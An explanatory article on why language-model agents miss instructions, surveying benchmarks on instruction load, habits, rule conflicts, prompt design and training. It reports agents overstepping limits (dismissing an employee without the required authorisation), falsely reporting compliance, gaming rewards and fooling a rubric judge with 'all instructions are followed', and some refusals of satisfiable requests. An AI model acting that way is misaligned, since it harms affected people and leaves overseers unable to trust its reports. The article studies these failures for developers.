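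Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%, and GPT-5.5's from 21.5% to about 32%. The two models scored about the same under strict grading, but when GPT-5.5 failed, it more often missed more than one criterion. *OctoBench* (2026), which tests eight models on programming tasks in real code repositories, likewise found that models often failed the whole task despite a high success rate on single checks. Compliance in its tests also varied markedly with the program that ran the model as an agent, such as Claude Code or Droid.

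The failed runs show that an agent can read a rule and still break it. In a human resources task, a vice-president emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. The handbook allows this only with written authorisation from one of two named people, and the vice-president is neither. GPT-5.5 dismissed the employee in all three runs that Surge AI describes. In one, it searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead.

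In a finance task, any expense above $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but the only approval for one $7,500 item came from the junior analyst who had spent the money. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the analyst's profile, then misidentified him in its reasoning as the finance controller and cleared the item. More reasoning does not reliably prevent such errors. The higher reasoning setting raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, left GPT-5.5's unchanged and lowered GLM 5.2's by 2.7 points.

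### Where the three studies agree

Because the studies count different things, their headline percentages cannot be compared or averaged.

| | Voria and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Panavas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the rules | developers' context files | developers' messages and evident intentions | handbooks that experts wrote for the test |
| Evidence of a miss | a script's verdict on a commit | a developer's objection | a program's verdict on the final state |
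| Headline figure | 59.8% of applicable commits, averaged over rules | 38.3% of complaints | 36.2% of complete runs, for the best model in July 2026 |
| What escapes the count | rules that leave no trace in files | faults that nobody mentions | misses outside the listed criteria |

The studies do agree that misses recur. In the commits, an agent that broke a rule once usually broke it every time. GPT-5.5 carried out the same forbidden dismissal in run after run. Of the developers' sessions that followed one with a complaint in the same project, 52% also had a complaint, compared with 34% of the other sessions. Some of that difference may come from developers who complain more readily, but the overall pattern makes it unwise to assume that the next attempt will follow a rule the last one broke.

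Two of the studies also suggest that how well a model does a task is partly separate from how well it follows the task's rules. Tang and colleagues found that constraint violations and faulty code occurred in the same session about 30% less often than chance would predict. In HANDBOOK.md, agents often did most of the job but missed a single requirement, frequently an approval or a hold that the handbook imposed. A model that writes better banking code may therefore still put the log in the wrong place.

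Finally, an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence of compliance. More than a fifth of the episodes in the developers' sessions involved a false report, typically a claim that something worked when it did not. In nearly every failed run in HANDBOOK.md, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had broken. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted a laboratory result that had expired a day earlier, without opening the file, and reported that it had processed the case strictly according to procedure. Rule 2 is still prompt-only if a pipeline checks it by asking the model whether `bank.py` logs every call before acting on it and accepting the answer.

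## Why does a model miss an instruction it has been given?

Rule 2 was in the prompt, yet the bank code in the first section writes its log after the withdrawal. The model may have had too many rules to satisfy at once, or the rule may have lost influence by the time the model reached `call`. Perhaps most similar code in its training data writes the log last. In other cases, two rules conflict or one rule can be read two ways. Training that rewards working code more than compliance with side conditions could also contribute.

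Researchers can rarely tell from one faulty file which of these causes produced the error, so they look for patterns across thousands of outputs. Experiments have varied the number of rules, the length of the text and the presence of a contradiction. The evidence for habit comes mostly from comparing different rules, and the explanation based on training is an inference.

### Too many rules at once

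*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on IFScale, a benchmark that asks a model to write a business report using every word on a list of 10 to 500 words. Each word counts as one instruction, and a program checks for exact matches. When the list had 500 words, the best model included only 68% of them.

Accuracy declined in three patterns as the list of required words grew. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 made almost no errors up to about 150 words, then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and levelled off between 7% and 15%. On long lists, the models mostly left words out and seldom used a wrong form, such as "accountable" for "accountability". They also missed words late in the list more often than early ones, especially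 when the list had 150 to 200 words.

Those scores are now out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI systems, repeated the test in May 2026 and reported in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) that newer models included all 500 words. When Arize lengthened the list to find their limits, DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at about 750, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 99% up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

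But in Vasileva's tests, described earlier, the same GPT-5.5 met every constraint less than half the time once there were seven. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since a model that includes 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50 and would fail a test that required all of them. The kind of instruction matters too. A model only has to write a required word once, whereas an exact sentence count constrains the whole text. Vasileva found that models included required words 98% of the time when that was the only constraint, and 80% of the time on average across all list lengths. They met an exact sentence count 100% and 54% of the time, respectively.

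Rule 1 of the simulated services is like the requirement to include a word, because the model can satisfy it by writing `class Service` once. Rule 4 is more like the sentence count, because every operation that can fail has to return its error in the fixed form, and a single `raise` breaks the rule.

In most tests of instruction load, adding an instruction can also make the task itself harder. For example, a word limit and a required number of paragraphs constrain the same text, so a drop in adherence may come from the difficulty of satisfying both rather than from the number of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by using rules that cannot conflict. The model receives a meaningless list of nouns and rules such as `lake -> stone`, which means "replace every *lake* with *stone*". No two rules affect the same word, and every word has exactly one right outcome.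 GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024, worked through 2,958 of these tasks, with 1 to 256 rules each and 642,430 words to replace in total.

Kutomanov reports the effects in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct replacement. The table shows how each factor changes the log-odds while the other factors stay the same.

| What increases | Change in the log-odds of a correct replacement |
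|---|---|
| Number of rules | −0.43 for each doubling |
| Place of the rule in the list | almost none for the first eight, about −1 for the 65th to 128th |
| Share of words that need replacing | about −1 at one word in 16, about −9 when every word needs it |
| Length of the text | almost none up to about 270 words, then −1.6 for each doubling |
| Position in the answer | little at first, then −2.7 for each doubling |

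Going from one rule to eight doubles the number of rules three times, which lowers the log-odds of applying each rule correctly by 1.29 and leaves about 27% of the original odds. If a model applied a single rule correctly 99.9% of the time, it would apply each of eight rules correctly about 99.6% of the time, so misses per rule would rise from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 275, even though the rules are unrelated.

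The same figures give a model's capacity, the number of rules it can follow at once. Let a(r) be the loss in log-odds from adding rule number r. The capacity is the largest m for which a(2) + … + a(m) still leaves the probability above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 95%, GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 or 38 rules, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. With eight rules, it got about half the replacements right in a text made up of eight distinct words and nearly all of them right in one with 64, although that text was longer.

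Load depends on how often the rules apply as well as on how many there are. A calendar service with three operations and a bank with forty get the same eight rules, but the model has many more chances to break rule 4 when it writes the bank's code. GPT-4o mini is an old model, so its capacity is weak evidence of what current models can handle. But the experiment does show that load causes misses even when the rules never interfere with one another.

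Some misses that look like overload are caused by output limits or refusals. In Arize's longest tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used up its output allowance on reasoning and wrote little or no report. Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second in Vasileva's ranking when the output limit rose from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable requests that they failed. A pipeline can easily recognise a refusal because the reply contains no class.

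### The further into the work, the more misses

In Kutomanov's word lists, position in the answer had the steepest effect. Past a point between roughly the 80th and 600th word, depending on the length of the text, each doubling of the position cut the odds of compliance to about 7% of their previous value. Generated services are far longer than that, at around 2,000 lines each in one pipeline described earlier.

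In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) looked for something similar in real coding work. A context file told Claude Code to begin the body of every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. The instruction is trivial to carry out, so difficulty cannot explain a miss. Without the context file, the agent added the comment to none of 1,669 functions, so the comment does not appear by chance. The whole study covers 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, most of them written by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

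McMillan varied four features of the context file, which programmers often blame for missed instructions.

| Feature | Variants | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60%, 65%, 68%, 64% |
| Place of the instruction | top, a quarter down, middle, three quarters down, bottom | 68%, 63%, 64%, 64%, 62% |
| Number of files | one, two, four | 68%, 68%, 62% |
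| Contradicting instruction | absent, present | 64%, 64% |

None of the four factors had a statistically detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the data support the absence of an effect. For place and number of files, the study could have missed differences of less than about six percentage points.

The result on length seems to conflict with *AGENTIF* (2025), which tested instructions from agent applications that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Models generally did worse when instructions were longer or had more constraints. But *AGENTIF* scored every constraint, whereas McMillan padded the file with other project conventions and scored a single instruction. The two findings are consistent if additional requirements reduce compliance and additional text, at least up to 500 lines, has little effect. Neither study tested that explanation directly.

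Within a session, however, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by 5.6% on average with each further function. An agent that complied 80% of the time at the start (odds of 4 to 1) would comply about 69% of the time ten functions later (odds of 4 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 2.2 to 1).

This average combines tasks with very different declines. The odds fell by about 17% per function when the agent built an analytics dashboard and by 4.5% when it restructured a sidebar, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system. After its first miss in a session, typically at the fourth function, the agent still included the comment in 55% of the later functions.

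McMillan noticed the decline while examining the data and had not planned to test for it, so it needs independent replication. An agent also writes different kinds of code early and late in a session, which complicates the comparison. But the rate could fall sharply even within one kind of code. Among the dashboard's components, the reusable pieces of its user interface, 98% of the first three functions had the comment, compared with 66% of the fourth to fifteenth and 14% of the sixteenth to twenty-third. The rate stayed high throughout for functions in page and layout files. The cause is still unknown. For the word-replacement test, Kutomanov suspects the growing distance between the rules at the top of the prompt and the place where the model is writing, but did not test this.

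The task also made more difference than any feature of the file. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions for the dashboard but only 45.1% for the sidebar, although both tasks involved a similar number of functions. Only the sidebar task consisted mainly of changing existing code. The functions around the agent's edits lacked the comment, and the agent may have continued in their style, but the two tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Even in the two smallest tasks, with about one function each, the agent added the comment only 83% and 84% of the time, so it can miss the instruction in a short session too.

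Rule 4 is the most vulnerable to this kind of decline. In a bank with thirty operations, `do_deposit` and `do_withdraw` might return proper error dictionaries, while `do_close_account`, near the bottom of the file, raises exceptions. A developer who tested only the first few operations would conclude that the model follows the rule.

### Default ways of writing code

Even without instructions, a model is much more likely to write a program in some ways than in others, because those ways are common in its training data. Rule 3 requires random numbers to come from the generator that the pipeline supplies. Python programmers usually pick a random item from a list with `random.choice(items)`, which uses Python's shared generator. The rule makes the model more likely to write `self.rng.choice(items)`, but it has to outweigh the influence of the training data each time the code needs a random number.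 One lapse is enough to make the service behave differently on two runs with the same seed.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) provides evidence of such habits. Each of its 12 programming tasks had six constraints, two of which Tang chose in advance because they opposed what a model would probably do by default. One, for example, banned a standard queue class in a program that handles a queue of events. Across 247 completed runs, the models followed 99.8% of the ordinary constraints and 90.5% of those that opposed a default. Of the 47 failures in the whole experiment, 46 were on the opposing constraints.

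Tang also wrote every set of constraints in three forms, from full sentences to terse tags, and compliance differed by less than one percentage point between them. The models apparently interpreted the constraints correctly in all three forms, so misreading is unlikely to have caused the failures.

The average was 90.5%, but the 36 failures that Tang attributes to default habits all concerned the styling of web pages in just two tasks. In one task, the prompt required CSS Modules, a technique that keeps style rules in separate files, and the models wrote the styles directly into the page code in 17 of 21 runs. In the other, the prompt banned such inline styles, and the models used them in 19 of 21. All the other constraints that opposed a default together produced at most 10 failures in about 450 checks, or 2%. A strong habit can make a model miss an instruction almost every time, but most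 of the defaults that Tang picked were weak enough for a plain instruction to override.

A follow-up with eight other bans had the same uneven result. Claude Opus obeyed seven of them in every run, including bans on Python's logging module and on a popular way of inserting values into text. It broke the eighth, a ban on the `urllib` library, in all nine runs.

Rules that oppose a model's habits may also be harder to follow, and Tang's comparison cannot separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues came closer to doing so in Harness-IF by observing each model's defaults, and they found a much smaller penalty for opposing a default than the web-styling failures would suggest. Difficulty alone can cause misses. When Harada and colleagues gave GPT-4o one style rule at a time, it always indented correctly and documented its functions, but it obeyed the limit on line length in only 87% of programs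 and the rule on the length of variable names in 79%. Those last two rules involve counting characters, which language models do badly, so the model could exceed the line limit without preferring long lines.

Preferences from training could explain why agents in real projects followed most rules either always or never. These preferences are the same in every session, so one that overrides a rule once will probably do so again. This is plausible, but Voria and colleagues did not measure the agents' default behavior.

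### Rules that clash or have two readings

A further problem is that the prompt for one of Tang's two styling tasks required CSS Modules, which need a second file, but also required the whole program to be in one file. Tang attributes some failures to this conflict. But the conflict also casts doubt on the 17 failures attributed to habit in that task, since a model that wrote its styles inline was at least obeying the single-file rule. The 19 failures in the other task are better evidence that habit causes models to miss instructions.

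The `urllib` ban may have been ambiguous. The models communicated through a lower-level tool, as they were supposed to, but broke the ban by using `urllib.parse`, a part of the library that only splits web addresses into their components and sends nothing. A programmer who read the ban as "do not use `urllib` to fetch pages" would have done the same. Tang mentions this possibility, and the experiment cannot rule it out.

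Rule 6 of the simulated services has a similar gap. It requires `snapshot()` to return "the whole state", and the bank returns its account balances. Whether the state also includes the random generator's current position depends on how the developers want to use the snapshot. If they plan to restore a service and continue exactly where it stopped, they need the position too. Services in the batch may follow different readings, and the model could not work out which one the developers meant by reading the rule more carefully.

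When two rules conflict, a model has to break one, and its choice is surprisingly regular. In one of Vasileva's pairs, described earlier, models favored a required word over a ban on one of its letters. In another, which banned digits but demanded numbers that add up to a given total, they respected the ban 91% of the time and never met the demand. Neither demands nor bans always take priority, but the preference within each pair held across all 15 models. A developer therefore cannot assume that a conflict will show up as random variation between services, because models may break the same rule in every file.

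A contradiction doesn't always lower compliance with the rule the developer cares about. In McMillan's experiment, the second file banned comments inside functions, where the `// @tracked` comment belongs. The agent added the comment as often as it did without the ban. But it broke an instruction in every function, either by leaving out the comment or by violating the ban.

The same happens when a service's description conflicts with a rule, as with the shop that should save its receipts as files. If the model follows one, a checker for the other will report a missed instruction.

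### What training rewards

After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more probable. An obvious score for code is whether it passes its tests. The bank's two tests, a permitted withdrawal and a refused one, give the same score to a class that logs first and a class that logs last, so training on that score would not favour code that follows rule 2.

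Training that rewards passing tests could work against a rule that makes the code slightly harder to get right. Suppose code passes its tests with probability 0.95 if it breaks the rule and 0.93 if it follows it. If a passing program earns 1 point and following the rule earns a bonus b, the average scores are 0.95 and 0.93 + b. When b is below 0.02, training favours code that breaks the rule.

This argument is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and its numbers are invented. None of the experiments on load, length or habit varied how a model was trained. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train copies of one model in the same way except for whether the score includes side conditions.

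AdvancedIF, as summarised by Kutomanov, supports the part of the argument that says adherence to instructions depends on what training rewards. Reinforcement learning that rewarded Llama 4 Maverick for satisfying a complete list of criteria raised its score on such lists by 6.7 points. This result doesn't show whether rewarding models only for passing tests had lowered adherence in the first place.

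Models sometimes satisfy only the letter of a checkable instruction, as one would expect from training on automatic scores. In Vasileva's tests, one constraint required code blocks in the reply. Of the replies that passed, 82.4% contained empty blocks, including all of those from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. But the test's short texts gave the models little reason to include code, so an empty block may just have been the easiest way to comply.

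### Lost rules and unused rules

Whatever the cause, the network's internal activity may no longer contain any trace of the rule by the time the model writes the relevant line, or the trace may still be there and the model may write the wrong line anyway. A reminder would probably help in the first case but might do nothing in the second.

Models sometimes break a rule even though their output shows they had it available. In about a tenth of McMillan's sessions, the agent explicitly mentioned the instruction to add the comment but still left the comment out of 28% of the functions in those sessions. Tang likewise found that models could state a constraint correctly in a plan or a review and then break it, or fail to notice a violation, in the code. In the example described earlier, GPT-5.5 also searched for the required authorisation, did not find it, and dismissed an employee anyway.

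Silent omissions are harder to interpret. Kutomanov describes a test, MMMT-IF, in which models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while requirements for the form of their answers accumulated. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the prompt raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points. The models could evidently meet the requirements, which had been in the prompt all along, so the position of the requirements in the conversation must have weakened their influence. The test does not show whether any trace of them remained inside the network.

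One possible cause of the weakening is attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If attention spreads over more material, each rule contributes less. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Gong and Zhang, who trained small networks to detect whether the current item in a sequence matched the one n steps back. As n grew, attention became more spread out, which Gong and Zhang linked to the networks' limited memory. But a correlation in small networks trained on a memory exercise is weak evidence about why a large model puts a log entry in the wrong place.

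To find out for the bank, researchers could record the network's activity just before it writes the first line of `call` and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect from that activity whether rule 2 was in the prompt. If the probe worked equally well on banks that log first and banks that log last, the rule had left a trace in the network's activity in both cases. The trace might still not affect the choice of the next line, so researchers would also have to strengthen or remove it artificially and see whether the logging line moved.

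## How far do better prompts and better models close the gap?

Developers who use a hosted model cannot run that experiment because they have no access to the network's activity. They can rearrange the prompt, tell the model more about where its code will run, or switch to a better-trained model. With all three changes, the rules are still stated only in the prompt, so the value of each change depends on how many missed instructions it prevents.

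### Arranging the rules

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules for a short essay. Five rules were always present, including a word-count range and an exact closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. Eliav wrote the rules as plain text, prose, a table or Markdown (a simple markup for headings and lists). They went either in the system prompt, where developers keep standing instructions, or in the user's message. Eliav ran each combination 20 times per model and used a program to check every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all their rules.

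| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

With 120 or more rules, no model wrote an essay that followed all of them. If every rule were equally hard and misses were independent, Claude Sonnet 5 would have followed each rule 99.4% of the time in a list of 10 and 96.5% in a list of 40. Longer lists contain a larger share of easy word rules, so compliance with any given rule probably falls more steeply than this.

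Format made little difference for most models. Both Claude models scored within about two percentage points on Markdown and plain text at every list length, while Qwen 35B did better with plain text, by 4.8 points at 160 rules. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 80 rules, its compliance was 11 points lower when the rules were in prose than in plain text, and 15 points lower when they were in a table. Many of its failed replies contained only the end of what looked like the model's own check of the rules, with no essay.

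Placement mattered more, but its effect depended on the model. With 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku 4.5's adherence by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 8.7, and had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 5's. Developers would have to test where to put the eight rules for each model, and with so few rules the gain may be too small to detect.

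Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt may help more, as it did in the multi-turn test described earlier. But the requirements in that test had accumulated over many turns, so a pipeline that sends each request as a single message will probably gain less.

### What context files change

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured whether context files help coding agents solve real programming tasks. They ran four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 smaller projects whose developers had written context files. Each agent attempted the tasks without a context file, with one its own model had generated and, in the smaller projects, with the developers' file.

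Compared with working without a file, generated files lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points in the popular projects and 2 points in the smaller ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant. Generated files increased the cost of a run by 20% and 23% in the two sets of projects, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%, because agents with a file read more code and ran more tests.

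A task counts as solved when the code is functionally correct, however, and an agent can follow a context file without solving more tasks. Agents used `uv`, a tool that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file named it and less than 0.01 times when it did not. Part of the difference may come from the projects, because developers name `uv` where they already use it. But agents also used `uv` more with context files than without them on the same benchmarks, so the files did have an effect.

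*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models on a smaller set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53% of its tasks without a context file and 56% with one, while GPT-5.5 solved 59% without and 57% with. In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had chosen a poor design or got details wrong, and no fact about the project would have prevented either. One file's warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem to make Claude start the suite less often, 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, although that comparison covers only a handful of tasks.

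In *Measuring AGENTS.md*, Griffiths (2026) found that an agent finished one task 27% faster with a twelve-line AGENTS.md file, based on the median of five runs with and without the file. In a first attempt, which used single runs, the agent was 44% slower with the file on a different task. Griffiths wrote for the foundation that maintains the AGENTS.md format, but describes the file as guidance and leaves enforcement to automated checks.

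Rule 3 of the simulated services resembles an instruction to use `uv`, because it names the random generator the code should call. A context file may well get an agent to use that generator most of the time, but it is unlikely to make the bank's arithmetic more correct.

### Telling the model how its code will run

A model may also write unsuitable code because it does not know the conditions the code will run under. *Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) tested whether stating those conditions helps. In its main example, a shop's refund function credits the customer and then marks the order as refunded. If the server stops between these steps and an operator runs the job again, the customer may receive the money twice.

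Python's `sqlite3` library normally prevents this by opening a transaction, a group of changes that the database saves either completely or not at all. In *autocommit* mode the database saves each change immediately, so the function has to open a transaction itself. The researchers collected 9,100 solutions to 24 tasks from ten models and crashed each working program just before its writes. Of the database programs that survived every crash in the default mode, 54% left half-finished changes behind in autocommit mode, where the library no longer protected them.

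The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt. The table shows the share of working database programs that were unsafe in autocommit mode.

| Sentence in the prompt | Six local code models | Four API models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 54% |
| The code will run in production | 73% | 43% |
| The data must survive a crash and a second run | 52% | 27% |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 74% | 25% |

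The local models ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the API models, including Claude Sonnet 5, ran on a provider's servers. Naming the mode halved the share of unsafe code from the API models. The share from the local models fell by four points, which could easily be chance. A control sentence that named the default mode had about the same effect on the local models' code, so the content of the sentence made no difference.

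The cause of the gap is hard to isolate because the API models are mostly newer and larger, and they reason before answering. Reasoning explains only part of the gap. After the researchers named the mode, 28% of the programs from Google's Gemma 4 were unsafe with reasoning on, and only 35% were unsafe with it off.

Gemma 4 did best when the prompt contained both the fact and the requirement. Its unsafe share was 28% with the fact alone, 51% with the requirement alone and 2% with both. The developers of the simulated services could try the same with rule 4 by adding the fact that the program driving the services stops at the first exception. This might improve a strong model's code but might not change a small local model's.

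### Several passes instead of one

Developers can also spread the rules over several calls, so that one call writes the bank code and the next deals only with logging. This ought to help, because Harada and colleagues found that models follow a rule more often when it is alone in the prompt. The crash tests by Mahmud and colleagues offer some support. They gave the models 265 unsafe programs, stated the requirement and reported that testing had found a violation. The API models made 87% to 97% of the programs fully crash-safe. When the same models wrote programs for the same tasks from scratch, with a request for crash safety in the prompt, 59% to 81% were fully crash-safe.

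But every program in that repair test was unsafe, and the models had been told so. A pass over all 300 services would include many that already log correctly, and the study did not measure what a repair does to safe code. The typical repair also rewrote 37% to 77% of the lines, depending on the model. The local models introduced a new kind of failure in 13% to 34% of their repairs, and the API models did so in at most 7%. A pass that fixes violations of rule 2 could therefore break rule 4, so several passes are safest when the pipeline rechecks the earlier rules after each one.

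### Training on instructions

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for following instructions, provided that something can score the result. One method uses instructions that a program can verify. The developers take an ordinary request, append constraints such as a length limit, and write a checking function for each. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes 14,000 prompts of this kind. If vᵢ is 1 when a response meets constraint i and 0 when it does not, the reward for n constraints is:

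r = (1/n) · Σᵢ vᵢ

This reward depends only on whether a response meets the constraints, so a response can earn full marks without answering the request. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained small models with this reward in five configurations. The average score for meeting constraints rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.5 to 3.0. Large models can also meet a constraint without giving a useful answer. Asked a question with the constraint that the answer contain exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with "No." and the digits from 0 to 4, although it had explained the matter well without the constraint.

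Yoon and colleagues corrected the reward using two reference answers from the untrained model, one written with the constraints and one without. They computed how probable each answer was given the request alone. During training, they gave a bonus to a response whose probability fell between those two values if it met at least one constraint. They gave nothing to a response above the higher value, because very predictable text is often repetition. Quality stayed at 4.6, but the constraint score reached only 34.6. More than half of the original gain disappeared, which suggests that much of it had come from neglecting the request.

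Other requirements are too vague for a short checking function. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles these with rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria. One model, trained on experts' examples, writes a rubric for each prompt. Another, trained on experts' verdicts, judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the response earns 1 point if it meets them all and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward raised the share of Llama 4 Maverick's responses that met every criterion from 51.4% to 58.1%. A reward that gave partial credit raised it only to 53.6%, so developers who need strict adherence should probably use the all-or-nothing reward.

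The judge was also open to manipulation. Early in the experiments, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge gave those responses undeserved points. The researchers added a criterion that penalises such remarks. *QUBRIC* (2026), a later rubric method, improved scores on hard open-ended prompts by 5.5 points but lost 1.7 points on a test of strict formatting rules. Training can clearly improve adherence, but the gains so far are modest, and developers have to check whether performance drops on other tasks.

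### The newest models

Direct measurements of instruction following are scarce for the latest models. The results on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page cover coding, science and office work but include no such test. The older Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent ranking on 58 kinds of checkable constraint, with 83.3%. High IFBench scores are hard to interpret, however, because Yoon and colleagues found that leading models with higher scores tended to give worse answers.

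Tests of longer work are more informative. The table combines Anthropic's figures, the HANDBOOK.md scores from an earlier section, and results from a September test by Artificial Analysis (2026) of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | What a model must do | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANDBOOK.md | meet every criterion of an office task | Claude Fable 5: 36.2% | Claude Fable 5.2: 52.3% |
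| GDP.pdf | meet every criterion on long documents | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27% | GPT-6 Astra: 31% |
| AutomationBench | complete business workflows | Claude Fable 5.1: 31.4% | Claude Fable 5.2: 51.4% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | write changes that a project's maintainer would accept | Claude Fable 5.1: 32.4% | Claude Fable 5.2: 49.1% |

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% on AutomationBench, slightly higher than Claude Fable 5.2. All four tests measure both compliance and skill, because a model can fail by breaking a rule or by misreading a document.

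HANDBOOK.md comes closest to measuring adherence. If misses are independent, the two scores imply that the newer model missed 4.9% of the criteria and the older one missed 7.5%. That is about a third fewer misses since July 2026, which is fast progress, but the best models still fail nearly half of the runs.

### Is a better model enough?

There is a good case for simply using the best model and replacing it when a better one appears. A better model can improve compliance with every rule at once, including rules like "the code is readable" that no simple program can test. Enforcement code takes time to write and has its own bugs. Voria and colleagues, for example, found faulty checking scripts.

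Some weaknesses have disappeared quickly, such as omitting words from lists of 500. Long prompts are also becoming less of a problem. The programmer Simon Willison reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's test of finding eight items hidden in a long text, at lengths of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens.

The eight rules are far simpler than a 37-page handbook, and a strong model is cheap compared with a developer's time. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens. At roughly ten tokens per line, all 600,000 lines of the simulated services would cost about $240, plus the cost of the prompts and the model's reasoning. These are strong reasons for a programmer who generates one service and reads the code to rely on a better model.

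A pipeline is different because, as calculated earlier, even a small miss rate produces regular failures across a large batch. Developers would also struggle to establish that the rate is small. Suppose they inspect n services and find no violation of rule 2. The true miss rate q could still be as high as the value at which a clean sample has a 5% chance:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

A clean batch of 300 services therefore shows only that the model breaks rule 2 less than about 1% of the time. To show that it breaks the rule less than 0.04% of the time, the earlier target for one faulty service in 300, developers would need about 7,500 clean services, which is too many to read by hand. They would need a program that detects violations, and they could use that program to reject faulty services directly.

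The evidence also stops being reliable when the model changes. A new model can be better overall but worse at something the pipeline needs. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on GDP.pdf but scored about 45 rating points lower on another set of professional tasks, where it took about half as many steps.

Prompts also go out of date as models change. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* told developers that prompts for Fable 5 should work well without changes. The guide for the next version, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, has separate advice on approval rules and on instructions written for earlier models. Anthropic also rewrites its own prompts. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the standing instructions for two versions of Claude. The older instructions banned bullet points from reports unless the user asked for a list, while the newer ones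 allow them wherever they make complex content clearer.

The model can even change within a single batch. Claude Fable 5.2 has safeguards that block or limit some requests about biology and cybersecurity, and developers can have their programs send those requests to an older Opus model instead. If one of the 300 services is a simulated virus laboratory, an Opus model might write it, and the developers may never have tested their eight rules on that model.

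## What does a fixed interface guarantee?

Another program will later call `reset(seed)` and `call(name, args)` on the simulated virus laboratory, whichever model writes it. That program depends on a *fixed interface*, which is the set of names, signatures (a method's name and parameters) and data types that the pipeline sets in advance and that generated code must fit. Rule 1 requires the class `Service` with its two methods, and rule 8 protects the file of shared data types.

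So far, both rules exist only in the prompt. To enforce them, developers can have Python raise an error if a class lacks the methods, or have a program, rather than the model, write the fixed parts of the file. They can also block text of the wrong form as the model writes it.

### A base class for the model to complete

A Python class can inherit from another class, its base class, and then has the base class's methods as well as its own. The developers of the simulated services could write this base class by hand:

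```python
from abc import ABC, abstractmethod

class ServiceBase(ABC):
    @abstractmethod
    def reset(self, seed): ...

    @abstractmethod
    def call(self, name, args): ...

    @abstractmethod
    def snapshot(self): ...
```

`@abstractmethod` marks a method that every usable subclass must supply. The model then writes `class Service(ServiceBase):` and fills in the methods. If it leaves out `snapshot`, Python raises an error when the pipeline tries to create a `Service` object.

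But Python compares only the names at that point. It reports other faults at other times, or never:

| Fault in `bank.py` | When Python reports it |
|---|---|
| invalid syntax | when the pipeline loads the file |
| no method `call` | when the pipeline creates the service |
| `call` lacks the parameter `args` | at the first call |
| `call` returns a string instead of a dictionary | when other code tries to use the result |
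| `call` writes the log too late | never |

The bank from the first section would pass once its class line named `ServiceBase`, although it logs late and raises exceptions.

With a few lines of checking code, the pipeline can also confirm that `Service` inherits from `ServiceBase`, since otherwise the base class has no effect, and compare parameter lists using Python's `inspect` module. But a method with the right signature can still do the wrong thing. For example, `reset(seed)` might restart the random generator but keep the balances from the previous run, so the next experiment would start with money missing from Ana's account.

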